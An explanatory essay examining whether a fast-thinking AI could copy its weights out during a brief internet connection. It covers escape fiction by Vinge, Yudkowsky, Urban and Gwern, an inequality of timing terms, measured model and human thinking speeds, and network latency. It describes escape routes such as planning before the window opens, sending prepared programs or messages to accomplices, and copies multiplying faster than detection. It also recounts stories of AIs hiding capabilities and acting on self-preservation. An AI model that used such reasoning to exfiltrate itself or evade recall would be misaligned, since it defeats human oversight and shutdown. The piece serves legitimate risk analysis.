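# Machine thinking speed, human reaction time, and whether a brief network connection could let an AI copy itself beyond recall

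## The argument and where it came from

According to an old argument about the risks of artificial intelligence, a few seconds of internet access could let an advanced AI system permanently escape human control. The argument rests on how slowly people react compared with machines. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and minutes or hours to make sense of an unfamiliar alarm. On this view, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do days of planning before anyone moved to disconnect it. It could use the remaining connection time to copy itself onto computers that the AI's owners could neither find nor switch off, so disconnecting the original system would not stop the copies.

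Most of the people who shaped the argument did so before the present kind of AI existed, and they pictured a mind, or a program of no particular size. Today's systems have a definite size in bytes, run only on certain hardware, and produce text at a rate that anyone can time, so the argument can be checked one step at a time.

### What a model is, and what a copy of it would be

Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models. A model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody can read them as instructions. They are entries in enormous tables, and a comparatively short program multiplies the input through those tables to produce the output. Anyone who has the files and the program has the model. Copying the files, like copying a film or a spreadsheet, produces an exact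 duplicate and leaves the original in place.

A model's weights do nothing while they are stored on a disk. To use the model, an operator loads them into the memory of accelerator chips (processors, many of them related to graphics cards, that do huge numbers of multiplications at once) and runs an input through them. Engineers call this inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and each new token takes a pass through the weights, then joins the input for the next pass. What people call a model's thinking is mostly working that it writes out in this way before it answers. Thinking therefore has a speed, and dividing that speed by a person's speed at the same piece of thinking gives a speed ratio.

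A model that only writes text cannot copy anything. To do that, it must be part of an agent, which is a model plus software, called a harness, that lets it take actions in a loop. For example, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The computer that runs these commands is usually not the one that holds the model's weights. An agent may have full control of a small rented machine with an internet connection while its weights sit on separate servers that take in text and send back text. Such an agent is online but has no access to its own weights.

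"Copying itself" can mean several things, which are easily confused. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission. The copied files do nothing until something loads them onto suitable chips. A replica is a working copy that runs on another machine and no longer needs the original. Recall means finding and disabling every working copy. People also often describe an AI as copying itself when an agent has only taken control of other machines, or left small programs on them, while the model keeps running in its original location. If someone then switches off the original, the small programs may keep following their instructions, but without a model to direct them.

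### From a prisoner's advice to an hour online

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a clear early statement of the speed argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could restrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He described a prisoner who cannot leave the house, has only limited data access to the outside, and has masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

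At that ratio, one second for the masters is eleven and a half days for the prisoner, and the prisoner's year takes about half a minute of outside time. But the prisoner can get out only by giving the masters advice, which they have to accept and then act on at their own pace. Nothing in the thought experiment copies itself. Vinge also did not think very highly of speed alone. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at very high speed, would produce any human insight.

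The internet connection entered the argument through a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In the story, humans play the role of the AI. Earth is a simulation on a computer in another universe, whose inhabitants are slow and not very bright. People work this out from flickers in the stars, pretend to be stupid, and wait. They need thirty minutes of alien time to learn the aliens' psychology and talk their way to internet access, then five more to understand the network. The whole escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

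Those figures imply a speed ratio of about sixty billion, sixty thousand times Vinge's, so that one alien second lasts some 1,900 years on Earth. Thinking can have taken very little of the three days, since humanity needs only about a century, or a twentieth of an alien second, to solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding. Even at this ratio, the most extravagant in this literature, humanity must have spent most of the three days waiting for things that happen at alien speed, such as laboratories filling orders, vials travelling by mail and a dupe mixing their contents. Only when the resulting nanomachines exist can people act, in the narrator's words, "at a reasonable speed". There is no self-copying in *That Alien Message* either. Humanity gains machinery in the outer universe, with no mention of moving there.

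Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the fast-thinking machine its usual name, speed superintelligence, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum that cites the book, defines it as a mind with ordinary human abilities that works far faster. Bostrom distinguished it from collective superintelligence, which comes from organising many lesser minds, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people could not manage in practice. Bostrom also estimated that digital components are ten million times as fast as neurons. A machine may need vastly more elementary steps than a brain for the same thought, and the speed ratios measured on present models are far lower, so this figure is not a ratio of thinking speeds.

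A story by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why (2015) combines self-copying with a time limit. A company of fifteen people trains a machine named Turry to repeatedly handwrite the same friendly note. Company rules forbid connecting any self-learning AI to the internet, but when Turry asks for samples of casual English, the staff, worried about competitors, connect it for an hour. A month after they disconnect it, a poison gas kills every human on Earth.

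Urban then goes back over the hour. The machine had already become superintelligent, had hidden the fact, and needed a connection "only for a few minutes". Once online, it set off a large number of schemes involving servers, power grids, banks and people who did not know whom they were helping. It killed people through these schemes. It also uploaded "the most critical pieces of her own internal coding" to a number of cloud servers, but only as insurance against disconnection. A present-day model has no obvious critical pieces, since its weights work together and a tenth of the files is of no use alone. Urban does not say how large the pieces were or what ran them.

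A later story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, supplies those details. It appeared on the writer Gwern Branwen's website and draws on machine learning as it stood in 2022. In it, a model copies its weights out of a company at night. The files come to fifty terabytes, but the alarms do not go off, and the researcher in charge is asleep. The first copy runs "agonizingly slowly", as if on a laptop, and because it is the only copy outside the company, a single attack would destroy it. The model needs several more days and a great deal of money to get the hardware to think properly. It is interesting that events move most slowly in the story with the most engineering detail, but a writer can give a fictional machine whatever bandwidth the plot requires, and none of these stories is evidence that anything like it would happen.

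### Six premises and an inequality

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts set out the broader worry behind all of these. Its *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) is about the pace of events in general. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI makes events move fast enough, people will have no meaningful part in what happens, and a future that nobody controls is likely to be a bad one. The page compares this to driving, where a car travels some distance before the driver's foot reaches the pedal, and even perfect brakes cannot shorten that distance.

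The claim about a brief connection is a special case, and a much more specific one. Restated for models of the present kind, it needs six premises:

1. The system thinks far faster than people do.
2. It can turn that speed into useful action on the network before the connection closes.
3. Whatever it has to copy fits through the connection in the time available.
4. Hardware that can run the copy exists outside the developer's control, and the system can get the use of it.
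5. Copies multiply faster than people notice and respond.
6. When people do respond, they cannot find and disable every working copy.

The first three, with part of the fourth, come down to a sum of times. Call the time between a system gaining network access and losing it the connection window. For a replica to be running elsewhere when the window closes, the window has to be longer than the time for planning, plus the time for gaining access, plus the time for transferring the files, plus the time for starting them up. In symbols:

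W > H/r + A + S/B + L

W is the connection window. H is the time a person would need for the planning, and r is the speed ratio, so H/r is the time the machine needs. A is the time it takes to gain access to the model's own weights and to a machine that will receive them. S is the size of the files and B is the connection's transfer rate, so S/B is the transfer time. L is the time it takes to load the weights onto chips and start the copy running. L drops out if a small program or a human accomplice at the receiving end can start the copy after the window closes. The formula adds the stages as if they happen one after another, but some could overlap, which would shorten the total.

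The speed ratio divides only one of these terms, plus whatever part of A consists of thinking. Take a plan that would take a person eight hours. At a ratio of ten the machine needs 48 minutes for it, at a thousand 29 seconds, and at a million three hundredths of a second. Going from ten to a thousand saves more than 47 minutes, but going from a thousand to a million saves less than half a minute, which is negligible if the transfer takes an hour. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made the same sort of objection on a larger scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Kelly thinks that faster thought cannot speed up progress all that much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. His point still applies online, but with less force, because the slower processes there are other computers, many of which answer in a fraction of a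 second.

Much of the planning could happen before the window opens, as it does in Urban's story, where the machine has its scheme ready before it asks for the connection. In that case H/r is close to zero whatever the ratio, and a slow thinker with a good plan does nearly as well as a fast one. Speed during the window matters mainly for dealing with surprises, such as a password that does not work or a server that is full.

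The third premise also has a built-in exception. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent that runs on one does not have to send its own files over the connection. The receiving machine can download them from a public site and continue doing so after the agent has gone offline.

Satisfying the inequality gets one copy onto one machine, where somebody may switch it off the next morning. Premises five and six are about what happens after that, which depends on a different comparison, between detection time and doubling time. Detection time runs from the start of the unauthorised activity until somebody recognises it, and doubling time is how long the number of running copies takes to double. With a doubling time of one day and a detection time of ten days, one copy becomes about a thousand by the time it is detected. If hardware is too scarce for copies to double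 at all, there is still only one after ten days.

Human reaction time may not be the right measure of the window. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. A program that monitors outgoing traffic can cut a connection without waiting for a person to understand why. But the window in the classic argument is short only because someone is ready to cut the connection. Developers now routinely leave agents online for hours of ordinary work, which makes W very large, so the inequality may hold even for a system that thinks no faster than a person.

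The argument assumes that a system will try to copy itself, but nothing in the six premises makes it try. A model that never tries could satisfy all six and do no harm by it. Vinge's prisoner wants to get out because a person would. Wait But Why gives a reason, which is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. A machine built to write notes can't write any after someone dismantles it, so it has a reason to prevent that. This may describe some future system well, and researchers have run experiments to test whether present models behave this way, and under what instructions.

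### How many seconds?

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how fast it could unfold. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, polled experts on the prospects of high-level machine intelligence. Readers discussing the poll on an internet forum soon began arguing about whether a superhuman machine would spread everywhere within moments of being connected to the internet. Defenders of the claim pointed out that ordinary criminals already control very large numbers of other people's computers. They added that the machine could do its thinking in advance, so only bandwidth would slow it down. A sceptic replied that even the US National Security Agency could not take over the internet within moments of being ordered to, though it might be possible in days. The sceptic also asked how anyone could prepare an attack on software without knowing that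 it existed.

The more telling doubt came from the defenders' own side. One commenter, who did not find the claim extreme, still found it hard to see how any plausible AI could copy its entire code and memories over the existing internet within a few seconds, unless it had something like a gigabit link. This commenter thought a few minutes more reasonable and saw no real difference in safety between the two. Another participant noticed that the thread had conflated controlling many remote machines with spreading the AI itself across them. Control might take only moments, but spreading the AI so that it could survive the loss of large chunks of hardware would take a fair amount of time and probably better hardware.

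The boldest estimate, that an AI could feasibly leave its data centre in one to five seconds, comes from a later exchange, after large language models had arrived. Someone objected that an AI cannot download itself onto the internet in one second. The reply was that only connection speed limits it, and that leaving the data centre would be a first step, with spreading to most of the world's servers taking longer. A supporter of this view added that links in a modern computing cluster carry between 12 and 150 gigabytes per second, and that a model might take up around 100 gigabytes, or less if compressed.

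The division is correct. A hundred gigabytes takes about eight seconds at the lower rate and less than one at the higher, even without compression. But those rates are for cables that connect machines inside a data centre. The time needed to copy a model out of the data centre depends on the centre's link to the outside world, any limits the operator sets on that link, and how fast the receiving machine can take in the files. The hundred gigabytes is also an assumption, and the fictional model on Branwen's website was five hundred times that size.

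Those who argued that an AI could copy itself in seconds thought that a tenfold error would not matter, since anyone who cannot stop a copy in one second will not stop it in ten. That is fair if the only defence is a person waiting to flip a switch. The reasoning fails if the error is a factor of a thousand, which turns five seconds into nearly an hour and a half, long enough for an alarm to reach somebody who can act on it.

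## How much faster a model thinks than a person

Speed ratios of a million or more usually come from comparing chips with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a busy neuron fires about a hundred times. Dividing a clock rate of a billion ticks a second by a hundred gives ten million, which is Bostrom's figure for digital components. A more cautious comparison allows a thousand chip operations for every neural spike and still gives a ratio of ten thousand.

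### Clock ticks and tokens

A step of thought takes a model far longer than one tick of a chip's clock. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) calculated the difference for Nvidia's A100 chip, whose clock runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second. Reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The chip needs at least 4.5 millionths of a second to multiply any two tables of numbers, and about 100 millionths to do it efficiently. A typical model of the time had about a hundred layers with at least two multiplications in each, all done in sequence. At 100 millionths of a second each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model could write at most about 50 tokens a second.

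In those 20 milliseconds, the clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron firing a hundred times a second fires twice. The ten-million-fold advantage disappears. Someone replying to Erdil pointed out that two spikes don't make a thought either. Spikes are therefore as poor a unit for measuring thinking speed as clock ticks.

Another reply, from an engineer who works on inference chips, allows a slightly better comparison. Suppose a person responds to an event in 300 milliseconds. Nerves need about a third of that time to carry signals in from the eye and out to a limb. The engineer estimated that if a synapse can work a thousand times a second, the remaining time is enough for 187 neural steps in a row. Erdil's model also takes about 200 steps in a row to write one token. The person's 187 milliseconds is about nine times the model's 20, but the two kinds of step are not equivalent, and the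 similarity in their number is a coincidence that shouldn't be relied on.

The same engineer calculated what hardware would restore the million-fold speed advantage. It would need a separate multiplying circuit for every weight in the model, all running at full clock speed, and the model would then run one to two million times as fast as a brain. A model with 175 billion weights would need 175 billion circuits. Nvidia's H100, the best chip at the time, has about 564,000, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. If, as rumoured, each copy of GPT-4 ran on 128 H100s, that was about 2,400 times the hardware then used for one copy.

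Erdil doubted it because a single chip with enough circuits for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and light would take so long to cross it that the clock could not exceed about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer replied that nobody would make it as one chip, and that ten thousand smaller chips, linked optically, could each keep a fast clock. This is true, but a signal still has to pass through all of them before the next token can begin. The engineer also thought that nobody would build such a machine, because slower hardware shared between many users earns far more money.

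So physics permits a much higher ratio than today's, on hardware that doesn't exist. Measuring today's ratio means timing both current models and people.

### What a person gets through in a second

Pressing a button when a light comes on takes a fifth to a quarter of a second. This is the easiest case, with one signal and one response, both known in advance. In 1952 the psychologist Hick found that reaction time increases linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, a result that *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes as the first sign of a constant rate of information processing. The rate in such experiments is about 5 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Each doubling of the options therefore adds about a fifth of a second, so choosing among 32 takes about a second longer than responding when there is only one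 option.

That 5 comes from a collection of such rates in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the Caltech neurobiologists Zheng and Meister. They put the throughput of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. To get this figure, they count how many different things a person could do in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In plainer terms, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the typist could produce any of about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

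Zheng and Meister argue that finger speed doesn't explain this rate, citing people who look over a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting a cube that could have been in any of 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, which is 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. Blindfolded solvers also tend to divide their time about equally between looking and moving. If hands were the bottleneck, looking should take much less time. Memory champions reach similar rates, at 18 bits a second for a shuffled pack of cards and 5 for strings of binary digits.

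The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20, but Zheng and Meister's own table includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower rate, only 3 to 4 bits a second, for cognitive control, the process of selecting what to attend to. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, they varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then used people's mistakes to estimate the capacity.

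The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that let a person stand, walk and recover from a stumble. The blog post *Humans (seem to) process information at 10 bits per second* (2024) quotes Sauerbrei as saying that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and planning an escape is a conscious task.

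A more difficult doubt about the speed ratio is that people may plan faster than they can express their plans. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from behaviour produced through a natural body. People could therefore have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and its speed is an open empirical question. The cube solvers are evidence against a much faster stream, since they had nothing to express while they were looking, but they are a special group doing one unusual task. If silent planning runs at ten times the pace of speech, every ratio below that uses speech as the measure of human speed is ten times too high.

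Speech is still the most practical comparison, because models think by writing out words. Zheng and Meister cite a recommended pace of 160 words a minute for narration, and 150 is a convenient round number. Using typing instead would exaggerate the model's speed advantage. Most people type far fewer than 120 words a minute, and a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*.

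### How fast models write in late 2026

Multiply tokens per second by 0.75, the number of words in a token, and by 60 to get words per minute. Divide by 150, and the result is the speed ratio against speech:

r = 0.3 × tokens per second

Erdil's 50 tokens a second gives a ratio of 15. Leading models at ordinary settings still run at close to that speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a fast mode with a median speed of 84 tokens a second on live traffic, according to Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to many models. Anthropic sells a fast mode for its best public model that is up to 2.5 times as fast as normal, at double the price, according to its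 *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The much higher speeds come from specialised chips. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second depends on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Ordinary chips keep the weights in separate memory and have to fetch them again for every token, while Cerebras's wafers have memory right beside the circuits that do the multiplying. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on this hardware, 6.7 times as fast as the best cloud service using ordinary chips and 23 times the median. The highest figure, more than 4,400 tokens a second, is for a much smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the newest Cerebras system, the CS-4. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* notes that this is the company's own measurement.

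| Model and service | Tokens per second | Speed ratio against speech | Five seconds of output, read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 25 | 2 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 19 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 | 25 minutes |
| A round figure | 2,000 | 600 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | 4,400 | 1,300 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
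| A ratio of one million | 3.3 million | 1,000,000 | 58 days |

The round figure of 2,000 tokens per second is generous for a capable model today. At that rate, a model produces 10,000 tokens in five seconds, or about 7,500 words, which would take a person 50 minutes to say at 150 words a minute. Fifty minutes is far less than 58 days, but it is still enough time for useful thinking, while a person with a hand on the switch has only five seconds.

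The last row also shows how far away a millionfold speedup is. At 3.3 million tokens a second, each token takes 0.3 millionths of a second. Erdil's chip takes fifteen times as long to do a single multiplication, and each token requires about two hundred multiplications. Even on the CS-4, a signal takes at least 2 millionths of a second to pass from one wafer to the next, according to Cerebras (2026), in which time the imagined machine would write six or seven tokens.

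The relevant quantity in the escape inequality is the planning time, H/r. A plan that takes a person eight hours takes half an hour at the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, about two minutes on Ultrafast, and 48 seconds at 2,000 tokens a second. All of these are longer than a five-second window, so a model running at these speeds would have to finish its plan before the connection opened, as Urban's Turry did.

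A model also takes time to process its input before it produces the first token. Vercel's median for this delay in GPT-6 Astra's fast mode is 1.1 seconds, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* warns that the extra speed applies only to the writing that follows. The delay usually recurs each time an agent receives the result of a command. With three such turns in five seconds, GPT-6 Astra would have 1.7 seconds left for writing, enough for about 140 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

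Whole tasks speed up less than the writing does. Cerebras (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast with the same model on the standard service. Ultrafast produces tokens up to 14 times as fast, but the model finished a set of legal, financial and engineering assignments only 5.6 times as fast, and a set of hard exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If the tokens came 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 percent of the original time on the assignments, and 8 percent on the exam, went to something other than writing. Even if writing took no time, the model would finish the assignments only about nine times as fast as on the standard service, and the exam questions about thirteen times as fast.

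A model that writes about twenty times as fast as people talk can still take most of an hour to finish a task when it has to operate other software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models use a desktop computer, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One chain of thought or many

A data centre can run an enormous number of chains of thought in parallel, but this doesn't make any one of them faster. In the 20 milliseconds that Erdil's chip needs for one token, it can produce the next token for many separate conversations, because they don't depend on one another. Within a single conversation, it has to produce the tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it.

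Buying more chips doesn't get around this either. When engineers split a model across several ordinary chips, the chips have to exchange results after every layer. Cerebras explains that each added chip slows this exchange and leaves less work for the next chip to speed up, so beyond some point adding chips makes a single answer slower. Cerebras has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative, but Erdil, who has no such interest, made the same distinction between doing more at once and doing one thing sooner.

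*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives a guess of around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 running at any one time in August 2025. Working in parallel at 50 tokens a second each, they would write 50 million tokens in five seconds, or more than 37 million words. But no single line of thought would be longer than 250 tokens, a little over a minute of speech.

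How much parallel copies help depends on the job. They can divide the work of searching a thousand documents for one fact almost perfectly, but they can't divide ten moves that each depend on the result of the last. In the inequality, parallel copies shorten H, the human planning time, but only down to the time taken by the longest sequence of steps that must be done in order. A machine can also use spare copies to improve quality, by running ten attempts at the same step and keeping the best. Gwern suggests in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a small, fast model could match a much larger, slower one this way.

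A person can't do any of this alone. Meister told Scientific American that in practice "we can have only one thought at a time", and called the reason a deep mystery. A team of people can do it, and companies use teams to respond to alarms.

### Whether tokens measure thought

Writers on this subject often call the 50 minutes, or the 58 days, the machine's "subjective time". In this argument, the term means only the number of steps completed. The phrase suits Vinge's prisoner, who has years with nothing to do but think, better than it suits a language model, which computes only when the software around it requests another token. In the two seconds an agent might wait for another computer to respond, a person thinking 600 times as fast as normal would have twenty minutes to reflect, but the agent's model normally does no thinking unless the harness is built to keep it busy. Whether such a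 system has any experience is a separate question, and the answer wouldn't affect when the files arrive.

It is less clear that tokens are the right steps to count. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when it came out, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on an index of coding agents and used fewer tokens than any other agent there. It presumably gets more done per token. A model that writes half as many tokens at the same speed finishes in half the time, but its measured speed relative to a person stays the same.

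Erdil made a broader version of this complaint. Random tokens can be generated very fast, and better tokens take longer. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil argued that it could fairly be said to think faster on a hard problem. By raw speed, a pocket calculator would think faster than either. Erdil preferred to compare total computation. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about what one H100 does. From this, Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

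I think most readers would side with the commenters who resisted that conclusion.

One commenter noted that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. The same commenter granted that models could produce little except boilerplate at the time, which somewhat weakened the comparison. That concession is now dated, because developers commonly leave agents to work for hours or days, according to Cerebras.

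Another commenter proposed a better test, comparing how long a person and a machine take on the harder tasks that both can do. The commenter estimated that, by this test, 2024 models were ten to a hundred times as fast as people. Erdil estimated that machines write text about twenty times as fast as people and multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast. The test also allows for machines that are good but slow. Erdil recalled that around 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think.

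The speed ratio for one task is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for another. A model writes prose or code somewhere between fifteen and a thousand times faster than a person. There is no measured ratio for planning an escape from a data centre, and 0.3 times the token rate is a stand-in for it.

### What could raise the ratio

Using a smaller model is the quickest way to gain speed, but it lowers quality. In August 2024 the same Cerebras hardware ran a model with 8 billion weights at 1,800 tokens a second and one with 70 billion at 450, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison repeated in *Cerebras Inference* (2024). Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. Willison had both this model and the regular one draw a pelican riding a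 bicycle. The regular model was significantly slower but drew a much better pelican.

Chips are improving too, but developers have used much of the gain to run bigger models. Specialised chips went from 500 tokens a second in February 2024 to more than 2,000 that autumn, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later, the fastest service for a leading OpenAI model runs at 750. Extrapolating from internal tests, Cerebras expects the CS-4 to exceed 1,000 on models with over 10 trillion weights. Projecting the 2024 trend forward would have given a far higher ratio of model speed to human speed for the best models by now.

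Hardware could probably run models much faster than it does now. One person replying to Erdil compared power instead of clock speed, and estimated that a modern processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain does. If engineers could run the brain's computations on silicon, they could run them much faster than the brain does. No one knows whether a future model's computations would resemble the brain's.

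The largest gains may come from not writing the reasoning out. At present a model turns the result of each pass into a token before it starts the next, which reduces a complicated internal state to a single word. A model could instead feed the numbers that make up that state directly into its next pass. Gwern calls written-out reasoning highly wasteful and expects that developers could compress it a great deal, first into terser text, then into such numbers, and finally into a few passes. Tokens per second would then be a poor measure of thinking speed, and nobody could follow the reasoning by reading it.

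Gwern also lists chips with one model's weights permanently wired in, higher clock speeds with more aggressive cooling, and processors that use light. Gwern starts from a demonstration in which a model running at 1,500 tokens a second wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, and would not be surprised if all the improvements combined cut that to 10 milliseconds. The model in the demonstration ran at 450 times a person's speed, so this further 150-fold speedup would be equivalent to nearly 70,000 times a person's speed.

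This is speculation by someone who follows the hardware closely, and the speedup is still only about one-fifteenth of a million-fold. It would be more than enough for the escape argument. Five seconds would equal almost four days of human thinking, and the eight-hour plan would take less than half a second. Gwern observes that a model running at that speed could write and run a new program before a signal had travelled to another computer and back.

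## What can be done online in a few seconds

A faster AI model does not shorten the time a signal takes to cross a network. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip (the signal and its reply) to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 100 milliseconds. *SQL Slammer*, a blog post about a computer worm, puts typical internet round trips at 50 to 200 milliseconds, depending on geography.

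### Round trips

If each exchange has to wait for the answer to the previous one, five seconds allows at most 50 exchanges when a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, and 25 when it takes 200. To Vinge's prisoner, a single 100-millisecond wait would feel like 28 hours.

Fifty is a generous figure, because setting up a secure connection to a new server typically takes two round trips, and the first useful answer arrives after a third. At that rate, a program could get answers from about sixteen new servers in five seconds if it contacted them one after another.

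The other computer also needs time to do the work. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median time of 0.97 seconds for 30 requests to two public web services, and 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. One model reply and one web request would therefore take 5.2 seconds, so a five-second window would close before the agent had finished its first turn. The researchers chose the reply lengths, and they found shorter waits in agents that companies use. Even if everything took half as long, an agent could complete only about two turns in five seconds.

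Contacting thousands of servers at once avoids some of this, but only for steps that don't depend on one another. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two standard tests of agents, one on research questions and one on software repairs, only 15 to 25 percent of actions could have run at the same time as the previous action.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for other computers. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 28 seconds, and thinking a thousand times as fast cuts it to 20.08. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 20 seconds of waiting, so the task can run at most five times as fast unless the waits get shorter.

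Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a machine. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the original time, and becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

The 80/20 split is realistic for some work. Bai and colleagues found that an agent answering research questions with live web searches spent 19 percent of its time waiting for its tools. But the share varies widely between jobs. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 software repairs by two small models and found that the model's thinking took less than half the time. *JS²* (2026) reports short programming exercises in which the model accounted for 99.87 percent of the time.

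| Measured by | Kind of work | Time not spent on the model | Most that infinitely fast thinking could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Software repairs, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Bai and colleagues | Searching and browsing the web | 37% | 2.7 times |
| *JS²* | Questions needing web searches | 28–40% | 2.5 to 3.5 times |
| Bai and colleagues | Research questions | 19% | 5.3 times |
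| *JS²* | Short programming exercises | 0.13% | About 770 times |

The last row shows that Amdahl's law doesn't always put a low limit on the gains from faster thinking. When a model writes a small program and runs it immediately, there is hardly any waiting, so faster thinking speeds up nearly everything. An escape over a network would involve more waiting, as in the other rows, but planning it might involve as little as in the last row.

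Waiting also takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. If the research agent wrote its text 14 times as fast, the speedup OpenAI advertises for Ultrafast, waiting would rise from 19 percent of its time to 77 percent, and the whole job would finish only four times as fast.

Some of the waiting can overlap with the thinking. Bai and colleagues built a system that guesses the model's next action and starts it while the model is still reasoning. On research questions, this cut the median time from 34.7 seconds to 31.2 seconds. The details of the action were hard to guess. At the start of its reasoning, the model could name the right tool 98 percent of the time, but it got the whole request exactly right less than 8 percent of the time.

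### Slow steps

In *TraceLab* (2026), coding agents' actions took 16.8 seconds on average, more than three times a five-second window, but the times varied widely. For Anthropic's Claude, 70 percent of actions finished in under a second and together made up less than 1 percent of the waiting time. The 5 percent that ran for over a minute made up 92 percent of it. A plan that must finish in five seconds can't include any of these minute-long actions.

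Installing and starting software is often among the slow steps. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, starting the agent and its working environment took 31 to 48 percent of the total time. For a task of median length, about eight minutes, that would be two and a half to four minutes. Much of that time came from how one program prepares large files, so a better setup would be faster, but the figure excludes the time to download those files.

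Logins can be slow by design. Many services lock an account for a while after several wrong passwords, or send a code to somebody's phone. If a person has to approve a payment or answer an email, the wait may last overnight.

### Planning before the connection opens

All these limits apply to a model that does its thinking while it is connected. If it plans beforehand, as Urban's Turry did, it needs the connection only to send a program or message it has already written.

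A prepared program runs without waiting for the model to generate tokens. If it reaches another machine, it can keep running there after the original connection closes, so slow installations don't have to finish within the five seconds. Similarly, a message to a person takes a fraction of a second to send, and the recipient can act on it the next morning.

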